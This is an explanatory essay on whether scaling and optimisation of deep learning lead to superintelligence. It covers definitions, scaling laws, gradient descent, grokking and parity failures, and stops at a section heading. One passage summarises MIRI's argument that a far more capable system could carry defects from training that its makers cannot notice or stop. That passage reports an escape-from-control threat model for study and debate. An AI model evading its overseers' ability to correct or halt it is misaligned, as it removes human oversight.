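# Whether more optimisation of deep learning systems leads to superintelligence

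## The argument from deep learning's successes to superintelligence

In deep learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a large network until the network scores well on some measure of success. Programs made this way now translate, write software, predict the shapes of proteins, prove theorems and beat the best human Go players. Many of the people who build them expect that more optimisation, along with improvements to the approach, will lead to superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. Others acknowledge these successes but don't think they show that superintelligence will follow.

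### Training a network and using it

An artificial neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its input is a set of numbers that encode, for example, a sentence or the pixels of a picture. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums and passes them on. The final numbers represent a word, a label or a move. Large networks have hundreds of billions of parameters, which nobody writes by hand.

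Engineers write an objective, which is the number that training is meant to improve. A language model is a network that continues text, and its objective is usually a loss (lower is better) that depends on the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 2 bits if it was one quarter, and zero if the network was certain of the correct word. The training procedure, called gradient descent, computes the loss on some examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so conversations with the model don't change them.

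Developers use computing power, or compute, at three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made text and other data, which yields a base model. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts problems itself, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as a software test or a proof checker. Test-time compute is used after training, when the system works on a single problem by reasoning at length, sampling many attempts or searching among them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, that over the past year the training stages after pretraining have begun to match and overtake it as the largest users of compute. "More optimisation" therefore now means much more than a bigger network and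 more text.

### What counts as AGI and as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects eight of them. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work, and another requires it to automate nearly all AI research. A third uses a score across ten domains of human cognition, on which GPT-4 gets 27 percent and GPT-5 gets 57 percent. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without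 Thought*, disputes a commentary in *Nature* which held that today's language models already qualify as AGI.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the most familiar definition of the term, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues require artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In their comparison, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and the ASI finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that beat every individual scientist but no large laboratory could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs. However, their ASI may consist of millions of copies of one system, so a large and well-organised enough population of human-level machines could qualify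 even if no single copy is cleverer than a person.

The DeepMind report also uses a formal measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score is the sum, over every environment μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), where V(μ) is the reward that the agent can expect in μ and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Nobody can compute the score, but the report uses it to present intelligence as a continuum on which the human level is not a special point. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to placing intelligence on any single scale, and expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. Genewein and colleagues concede much of this for real systems. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman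 at many tasks from the start, since current models already are.

Their report describes four pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling up compute, models and data; new algorithmic paradigms; large groups of cooperating AI agents; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The pathways can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up the others.

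### Two essays behind the argument

The historical half of the argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but progress then stalls and a general method that can use more computation overtakes their approach. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. Sutton described a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed the pattern ultimately to the falling price of computation, and identified search and learning as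 the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

An advocate chose these four cases and gave no count of the general methods that failed despite receiving more computation. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search with more compute fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. So the lesson is better read as advice about which kind of method to improve than as a finding that methods need no improvement. Language models also fit poorly with Sutton's closing wish for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", because pretraining fills a network with what people have already written.

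In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to do that. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), took this as support for a "strong scaling hypothesis", which says that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasted this with a weak form, which he attributed to the DeepMind of that time. It says that researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece will scale once found.

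Gwern's argument that a text predictor could become intelligent rests on what the model still has to learn late in training. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains get smaller and the skills needed for them get harder. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, but readers would notice the difference. By his figures, people achieve about 0.7. He argued that the gap between a model and that number consists of everything the model does not yet understand, such as cause and effect, which characters in a story are dead, or what the guests at a dinner are scheming for.

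He acknowledged that this could fail if the training needed more text than exists, or if the networks kept absorbing surface facts without ever learning the underlying reasoning. GPT-3 convinced him that neither had happened so far. But he also wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody could say which abilities a given fall in loss would bring, and that is still the weak point in the hypothesis. In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he asks why artificial networks are "smart in such stupid ways" and proposes a major change in how developers scale them, which is quite different from simply training larger ones.

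### The argument in four premises

Critics wrote the argument out in steps early on. The sceptical post *larger language models may disappoint you* set down the enthusiasts' case in order to attack it, and began with the claim that more compute and data would keep lowering the loss without any new conceptual advance. The current form of the argument is broader, since it takes in reinforcement learning, search and new methods:

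1. One general method, adjusting a large network until it scores well on an objective, has solved many hard tasks that have little in common.
2. Where the method failed, more optimisation and modest new methods removed the failure.
3. Much more optimisation is available.
4. Nothing special happens at human level.

Therefore, the argument concludes, continued work of this kind will produce superintelligence.

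This argument is inductive, so someone could accept all four premises but not the conclusion, which extends a claim about many tasks to nearly all tasks. Perhaps the tasks solved so far share some feature that the rest lack, such as an easy way to tell a good answer from a bad one. If so, more successes of the same sort would add little support for the conclusion.

Premise 2 depends heavily on what "modest" means. Some people may see the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, as just another arrangement of layers, while others may consider it revolutionary because they think language models would be impossible without it. Someone who considers every past advance modest will expect a modest change to overcome the next obstacle too.

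Premise 3 has the most arithmetic behind it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on compute grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, or a factor of 1,000 if the trends last until the end of the decade. Each factor is uncertain, and the product is more so. Even if the estimate is right, capability would grow only linearly if each equal step required ten times as much compute as the last.

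On premise 4, the same report considers it unlikely that progress will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives of AI systems, because machines can benefit from more compute in ways that brains cannot. Developers can run AI systems faster, copy them along with everything they have learned, and pool the experience of many copies. An obvious objection is that pretraining data comes from people, so a network that learned to predict human text perfectly would, through pretraining alone, only match the people who wrote it.

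### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who say that AI is on course for superintelligence may mean quite different things:

- Scaling alone: present methods, made larger, suffice.
- Deep learning with additions: deep learning suffices once researchers add further new methods, some of them possibly large.
- Some route: the research field will get there, by deep learning or otherwise.

Anyone who accepts "scaling alone" must accept the two broader claims, but someone can accept both of those and still reject "scaling alone". An objection can therefore refute "scaling alone" without weakening "some route".

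Few people who build these systems still defend "scaling alone", if Genewein and colleagues describe the field correctly. They report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe will not reach even human-level AGI. They say it lacks much longer working memory, learning that continues after training, and sound decision-making in interactive settings. They class work on these as evolution of the present paradigm, so their view is a form of "deep learning with additions". They think the paradigm might reach ASI, but call the theoretical arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive.

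The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has warned about superintelligence for two decades, and its warning does not depend on large language models (LLMs) getting that far. Its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, says the answer is unclear. People used to object that LLMs work in a single pass and cannot reason at length, but models now write long chains of reasoning and then review them. Other approaches may succeed soon even if LLMs do not. MIRI discusses LLMs because they are what currently works, and says that its warning was always about superintelligence.

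The reply is logically sound, but the successes in premises 1 and 2 are successes of deep learning, so they support "some route" only indirectly, as signs that the field is good at getting past obstacles. The rest of the support has to come mainly from the existence of human brains, which shows that matter can be generally intelligent, and from the money and talent now at work on the problem. The "some route" claim also has no deadline, so a decade of disappointing results could not refute it.

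In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long a new paradigm might take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next event is about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so an advance of the same size has even odds of arriving within nine more years and a one in four chance of arriving within three. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has even odds of arriving within sixteen years and a one in four chance within five. The calculation assumes that the next big advance will be the one AGI needs, and it bases each estimate on a single past event. It is still enough to support his more limited point that AGI needing a new paradigm does not by itself mean AGI is far away.

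An objection to the claim that "some route" leads to superintelligence has to be of another kind. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to create such machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key innovations are still missing. Most informed sceptics do not doubt that superintelligence is possible. Williams (2026), who counts himself broadly among them, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that their best arguments concern speed and scale. Superintelligence may come later, and be more uneven and less powerful, than the people predicting it expect, but they could still be right about the direction.

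### Which premise each critic denies

The best-known critics aim at different places.

- Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, denies premise 2 for language models: Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that "just" scaling them will not give human-level AI.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, denies premise 1 as usually stated: Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, hold that high benchmark scores, often open to gaming, are no evidence of real-world flexibility.
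- François Chollet, who devised the ARC reasoning puzzles, denies that the successes in premise 1 measure intelligence, which he defines by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.
- Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose latest essay on the subject is *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), denies the step from many tasks to general ability: a machine's high score need not mean what the same score would mean in a person.
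- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, denies that premise 3 is enough with present methods: pretraining data is finite, and CTech quotes him as rejecting the belief that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed".

None of these objections applies to premise 4, and two of the critics are pursuing another route themselves. LeCun has started a company, AMI Labs, to build networks that learn how the world works and plan with that knowledge. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Alexander describes LeCun as working within deep learning but outside language models, and Marcus as expecting a combination of deep learning and something else. If Alexander is right, LeCun rejects "scaling alone", Marcus probably rejects both that and "deep learning with additions", and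 neither rules out "some route".

### Why arguments about catastrophe depend on the conclusion

The best-known arguments that AI could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe combine a claim about control with a claim about capability. MIRI's page *Why does gradient descent matter?* makes the claim about control. Engineers understand the training code but very little of what happens inside the resulting network. When they train it for a new ability, a simple optimiser finds a mostly working answer by trial and error, along with any unintended properties that come with it. If the system is weaker than its makers, they can notice and repair even a serious defect. If it is far more capable than they are at nearly all tasks, they may be unable to notice the defect, or to stop the system once they do. This argument is much weaker without superintelligence, though Sarma and colleagues point out that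 systems well short of general intelligence could still do great harm in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion.

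## What optimisation pressure is and how gradient descent applies it

Anyone who expects more optimisation to produce more capable systems needs a way to measure optimisation. Yudkowsky proposed one in a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst and finds the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The amount of optimisation, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. Each additional bit halves the share, so a share of one half corresponds to 1 bit, one quarter to 2 bits, and one thousandth to about 10 bits.

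### Blind selection and its returns

The simplest way to hit a small target is to generate many candidates at random, score them all and keep the best. If the candidates' quality follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that results from adding up many small independent influences, then the winner's average quality, measured in standard deviations above the mean, depends only on the number of candidates. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n candidates, up to 100 million. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a figure for ten billion candidates.

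| Candidates | Bits of optimisation | Average quality of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 33 | 6.4 |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million takes a thousand times the work and adds about 1.6 standard deviations. Doubling the result for a thousand takes about ten billion. If men's heights had a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of a thousand men would average 198 cm and the tallest of a million 209 cm. No realistic number of men would include one three metres tall. (All this assumes accurate scores. If the scores contain errors, selection also favours candidates whose scores are too high.)

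Blind search is even less useful when a candidate consists of many choices that all have to be right. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes how someone who is bad at tic-tac-toe could in principle produce a program that is good at it by listing every possible strategy, playing them all against each other and keeping the one that wins most often. This requires no understanding of the game, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of choices. A hundred yes-or-no choices give about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

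More compute hardly helps an exhaustive search. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would multiply it by ten billion over a decade. Each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of candidates, and ten billion is about 33 doublings, so the search could cover only 33 more choices. A search for anything as complicated as a useful program therefore needs a good prior (assumptions made in advance about where good candidates are likely to be) or feedback that narrows the search as it goes.

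In Yudkowsky's measure, a good prior helps by changing the baseline, which is the probabilities that outcomes would have if nobody were optimising. Typing a particular 40-character sentence takes about 190 bits if the baseline is random typing on 26 letters and a space. If the baseline is a text predictor as good as a person, which Gwern puts at 0.7 bits per character, a typical sentence of that length takes only 28 bits. Pretraining changes the baseline in this way. The best of 1,000 samples from a trained language model and the best of 1,000 random strings both have about 10 bits relative to their own baselines, but only the model's sample is likely to be readable.

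A number of bits is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline and ranking, and it doesn't measure how hard the search was. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a whole range. The two could score the same number of bits, though the second seems more impressive. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to measure effort, since a problem that one kind of search cannot solve may be trivial for another. A later commenter suggested reserving "power" for the result and using "effort" or "pressure" for the work a search method does. When people say that AI developers will apply more optimisation, they usually mean more pressure, in the form of more training steps, parameters or attempts, and the number of bits this adds depends on the method.

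Feedback on the parts of a candidate can greatly increase the improvement gained from selecting among the same number of candidates. *The power of selection* (2022) considers the case in which quality is the sum of k equal and independent parts. If each part can be scored separately, combining the best version of each part from the pool gives a result that is on average √k times as far above the mean as the best whole candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 100 parts, this gives 32 standard deviations instead of 3.2, which nobody could reach by drawing more whole candidates. In the post's genetic example, choosing the best version of each of 23 chromosomes gets about 4.8 times as far as choosing the best complete set.

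*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* draws a similar contrast in hiring, between searching for collaborators who already have many outstanding skills and training people who don't. If six skills are unrelated and one person in ten has any given one, only one person in a million has all six. Requiring a seventh makes the search ten times longer, while training someone in it takes only one more course.

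### One update of gradient descent

Local search falls between blind search and gradient descent. Cotra describes it as starting from a random candidate, trying small random changes, keeping a change that helps and repeating. This works, but it takes too much computation for a network with billions of parameters. Gradient descent instead calculates, for every parameter at once, how the loss would change if that parameter rose a little.

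Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and predicts that y = a × x + b. Both parameters are 1, and a training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 7. The model predicts 3, so its error is −4 and its loss, the square of the error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to b is twice the error, or −8. Because x is 2, changing a moves the prediction twice as much as changing b by the same amount, so the slope with respect to a is −16. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising a lowers it twice as fast.

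Gradient descent multiplies each parameter's slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, a rises by 0.8 to 1.8 and b rises by 0.4 to 1.4. The model now predicts 5, and the loss has fallen from 16 to 4. A second update gives a prediction of 6 and a loss of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, however, the first update would overshoot to a prediction of 15 and the loss would rise to 64, because the slope is only reliable close to the current parameters.

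In a network with many layers, an early parameter affects the loss only through the layers that follow it. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards, multiplying slopes layer by layer, until it has a slope for every parameter. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Developers usually average the slopes over a batch of randomly chosen examples, which makes each step slightly noisy, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

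Gradient descent lowers the loss far more efficiently than trying random changes and keeping the best one. In a network with a billion parameters, a small random nudge to all of them is almost perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent. Its component along that direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/32,000 of the nudge's length. The best of a million random nudges is 4.9 standard deviations above average, so it lowers the loss by about 1/6,500 as much as a gradient step of the same length. Finding that nudge takes a million runs of the network, while the gradient step takes the equivalent of a few.

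Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find parameters that work well. A large enough network can represent almost any function, but Cotra points out that this only means the right parameters exist. Gradient descent may be astronomically unlikely to find them. Even if gradient descent reaches a low loss on the training examples, the network may have memorised them and learned nothing that applies to other cases.

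### How a network that could memorise comes to generalise

Modern networks often have far more parameters than they need to memorise their training data. Many parameter settings then fit the data perfectly, and most of them could give nonsense on new cases. Classical learning theory suggests that such networks should generalise poorly, yet they often generalise well. No general theory explains why, but researchers have made substantial progress on small arithmetic problems, where they can examine how the trained network works.

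*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so it could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the table. It had about 400,000 parameters, or over eighty per training example when trained on half of the division table.

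On division, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 updates. It barely generalised to the half of the table not used for training until about update 100,000, and it needed close to a million updates to reach nearly perfect accuracy there. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking". With less training data, the wait became much longer. For a table of ways to rearrange five objects, when training used about 25 to 30 percent of the entries, removing another one percent of the entries increased the median wait by 40 to 50 percent.

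Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted these quickly and began to answer the remaining pairs correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training data. By then it had built a method that no one had programmed:

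1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. On a circle divided into 113 equal parts, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees.
2. It combines the sines and cosines with the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum of angles, which amounts to adding the two rotations. For 100 and 20 the total is 382.3 degrees, or 22.3 degrees after a full turn.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and that total. The score is highest when they coincide, and 22.3 degrees is the position of 7, which is the correct answer because 120 − 113 = 7.

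A single circle would give 6 and 8 nearly the same score as 7. The network therefore runs the calculation at five frequencies, going round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as fast, and adds up the scores. The five waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. Keeping only these frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, so the rest of the output had only been adding noise.

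They then checked when in training the method had appeared. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. From then to about pass 9,400 the circular method grew steadily and accounted for more of the network's performance on the training examples, while the loss on new pairs stayed flat. The jump came only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised. Gradient descent had been moving towards the general solution for thousands of updates before the test loss improved.

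Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, seems to push the network towards the general method. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger parameters than the circular method does, so once both give the right answers on the training data, weight decay favours the circular method. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking without weight decay or some other regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler parameter settings. But the million-update division run used no weight decay. It trained on random batches, which add noise, whereas Nanda and colleagues used the full training set for each update. Power and colleagues found that noise in training also helps networks generalise, so weight decay is probably one of several things that can favour the general method. Of those they tried, weight decay had the largest effect, more than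 halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives.

Mathematicians have proved part of this. Early in training, the parameters have barely moved, and the network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed features, a condition known as the kernel regime. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Do You Grok?* that in this regime, no network that treats all the symbols alike can do well on modular addition without training on a constant fraction of all possible pairs. Later in training, the features change. A two-layer network that fits its training data perfectly, and whose largest parameter stays below a bound, then generalises from substantially fewer pairs. Gradient descent with a small penalty on large parameters can find such a network. Nobody has proved anything comparable about a large language model.

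Recent work suggests that other networks also learn the circular method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks learn modular multiplication by turning it into addition, in effect using logarithms. Researchers had thought that networks learned multiplication in a messier way than addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3², 4 equal to 3⁴ and 1 equal to 3⁶. Multiplying 2 by 4 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 4, which gives 3⁶, or 1. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of periodic features in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, after it learned to add from pictures of numbers.

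However, grokking is a poor reason to expect that any stalled training run will eventually succeed. The delay before generalisation appears when data is scarce. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20 percent of the addition table because models trained on larger fractions generalise without the delay. Networks have also failed to learn some rules that fit on one line. Power and colleagues trained a network on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 with up to 95 percent of the table, and it only memorised its examples for as long as they ran it.

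### Parity, where the slope carries almost no information

The clearest failures of gradient descent involve a problem called parity. The input is a string of n random bits. The answer is whether a secret set of k positions, the same for every string, contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The learner sees many strings with their answers and has to work out which positions are in the set. With n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions and about 1.3 × 10^14 sets of 25.

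In a parity problem, finding most of the positions that count is no better than finding none. Suppose that 25 positions count and the learner has found 24. The missing bit is 1 half the time, and the learner's answer is wrong whenever it is 1, so the learner does no better than chance. The same was true when it had found 23, so a method that proceeds by small improvements has none to follow.

The examples contain enough information to solve the problem. Each one is an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a computer can find the hidden set from little more than n examples by eliminating unknowns, as in school algebra. But that information is hard to extract through slopes.

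Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on the version in which any subset of the bits may be the hidden one. Their network was large enough to represent every possible answer. It learned short strings, but at around 30 bits it did no better than chance in any reasonable time. They explained this failure by proving that, for fixed network parameters, the variance of the gradient across the possible subsets is at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of bits and G reflects how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the gradient is practically the same whichever subset is hidden, and following it cannot reveal the subset.

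The result holds for any architecture, including deeper or wider networks. The failure does not come from training getting stuck in a local minimum, a low point surrounded by higher ground, though people had often blamed such failures on this. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that the theorem does not strictly prove that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn parity, because the right algorithm could reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs. It suggests that a carefully chosen starting point might even make a random parity learnable in a feasible time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) repeats the caveat. Ordinary starting points don't seem to help in this way.

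*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the argument beyond parity to any large class of target functions that are almost pairwise independent, which roughly means that knowing one function gives you almost no information about another. For such a class, the gradient carries little information with any regular network and regular loss function, unless someone has carefully tuned the input distribution.

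If few positions count, a usable signal remains. Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient descent learns parities near the computational limit. According to Nanda and colleagues, who took the idea of a hidden progress measure from that work, it also proved that training amplifies a certain mechanism along the way. This fits the counts above, since 19,600 sets are few enough to search and 10^14 are a great many. A flat accuracy curve therefore has two possible explanations. The network may be making progress that the score doesn't reflect, as in grokking, or it may have hardly any signal to follow.

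Predicting text is very different from parity in this respect because, in Gwern's account, each thing a language model learns lowers its loss a little. A model that understands half of a paragraph predicts it better than one that understands none of it. This is probably a large part of why next-word prediction has worked so well as an objective. Other tasks look more like parity, because only a complete solution counts. Reinforcement learning often has this problem, since one reward for a long attempt doesn't identify which steps were good.

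### How a new method can supply the signal

When a task gives gradient descent no useful gradient, people can create one by changing how they present the task. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task from small images, each containing one straight line that sloped up or down. The network received k images at a time and had to say whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. Recognising a slope is easy, and so is working out the parity of three known bits. But when they trained a network on the final answer alone, it learned the task for k = 1 and k = 2 and failed completely at k = 3, even after 20,000 updates. When they also gave it the correct slope for each image during training, it reached a good solution within 2,500 updates.

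With three images, the network can learn about any one image from the final answer only if it already reads the other two correctly. At the start it can't read any of them, and the measured signal in the gradient was so weak that noise, including rounding errors, could hide it. The intermediate labels let the network learn to read slopes first.

Intermediate results would also make the parity of 25 hidden bits learnable. Suppose each training example showed, besides the final answer, the parity of the first two hidden positions, then of the first three, and so on. The learner would first have to choose among 1,225 pairs, and each later step would add one new position to a result already known. There would be about 2,100 possibilities in total, compared with 130 trillion in the original problem. This change in the training data helps more with long parities than a ten-billion-fold increase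 in compute.

Other repairs changed the network or the update rule and left the answers alone:

- In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a network to read 100 points along a bent line and report where the bends were and how sharp. With an ordinary layer, the loss was so much steeper in some directions than in others that any safe learning rate made very slow progress along the shallow ones. The number of steps grew at least as fast as n^3.5, where n is the number of points. A convolutional layer, which applies the same few parameters at every position, reduced this to n³. Rescaling its inputs then made the number of steps nearly independent of n. A deeper and more powerful network still missed the fine detail at the bends.
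- They also studied networks whose output moves in flat steps, which makes the gradient exactly zero. Gradient descent can't train them at all, but a different rule for small updates learned the task efficiently.
- *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) considers a simple network without an embedding layer, the learned table that gives each symbol its own list of numbers. It learned modular addition but failed completely on multiplication. With the table, the two tasks were equally learnable.
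- The choice of inputs can matter as much. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* cites attacks on a cryptographic problem that succeed because they use input distributions which make the gradient more informative. In the parity problem, a string with a single 1 in it shows immediately whether that position counts, so 50 such strings would give away the whole hidden set.

These experiments support the view that some failures of deep learning need a new method and can't be fixed by greater scale. They also show that the new method can be a small change. A convolutional layer has fewer parameters than the layer it replaces, and an embedding layer is only a table. But nearly all these fixes relied on someone's knowledge of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could supply the slopes because they had drawn the lines, and they chose a convolution after deriving the exact solution.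 An equivalent fix would be harder to find for a task that no one knows how to do.

Human writing contains some of these intermediate steps. Textbooks include worked solutions, programmers explain their changes, and people argue through a question before they answer it. A network that learns to predict such text gets feedback on each step as well as on the conclusion. Problems that people have never solved have no worked solutions to learn from, so the intermediate feedback has to come from another source.

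## What more pretraining buys

Researchers can forecast quite accurately how far a language model's loss will fall if they scale up its pretraining, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will then be able to do. The forecasts of loss come from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs of different sizes and extend to larger ones.

### From the first power laws to Chinchilla

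*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) was the first influential statement of the idea that loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow. The team trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of parameters, data or compute lowered it by a fixed percentage. For parameters this was about 5 percent, as long as neither data nor compute was holding the model back. When compute was split in the best way between model size and training, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute. Halving the loss would therefore take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The network's shape mattered far less than its size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with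 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero, but their formula had no term for this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained over 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the earlier words of a text don't fully determine the next one. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed number of operations,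 a larger model must be trained on less text.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The table applies these constants to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss (unrounded sum) |
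|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1× | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 |

Gopher was trained on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla on more data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, over 7 points higher than Gopher. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier team's failure to adjust the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run. Kaplan and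 colleagues had based their poor advice on a formula that fitted their data very well, and in the meantime developers had trained most of the largest models on only about 300 billion tokens.

### What a halving costs

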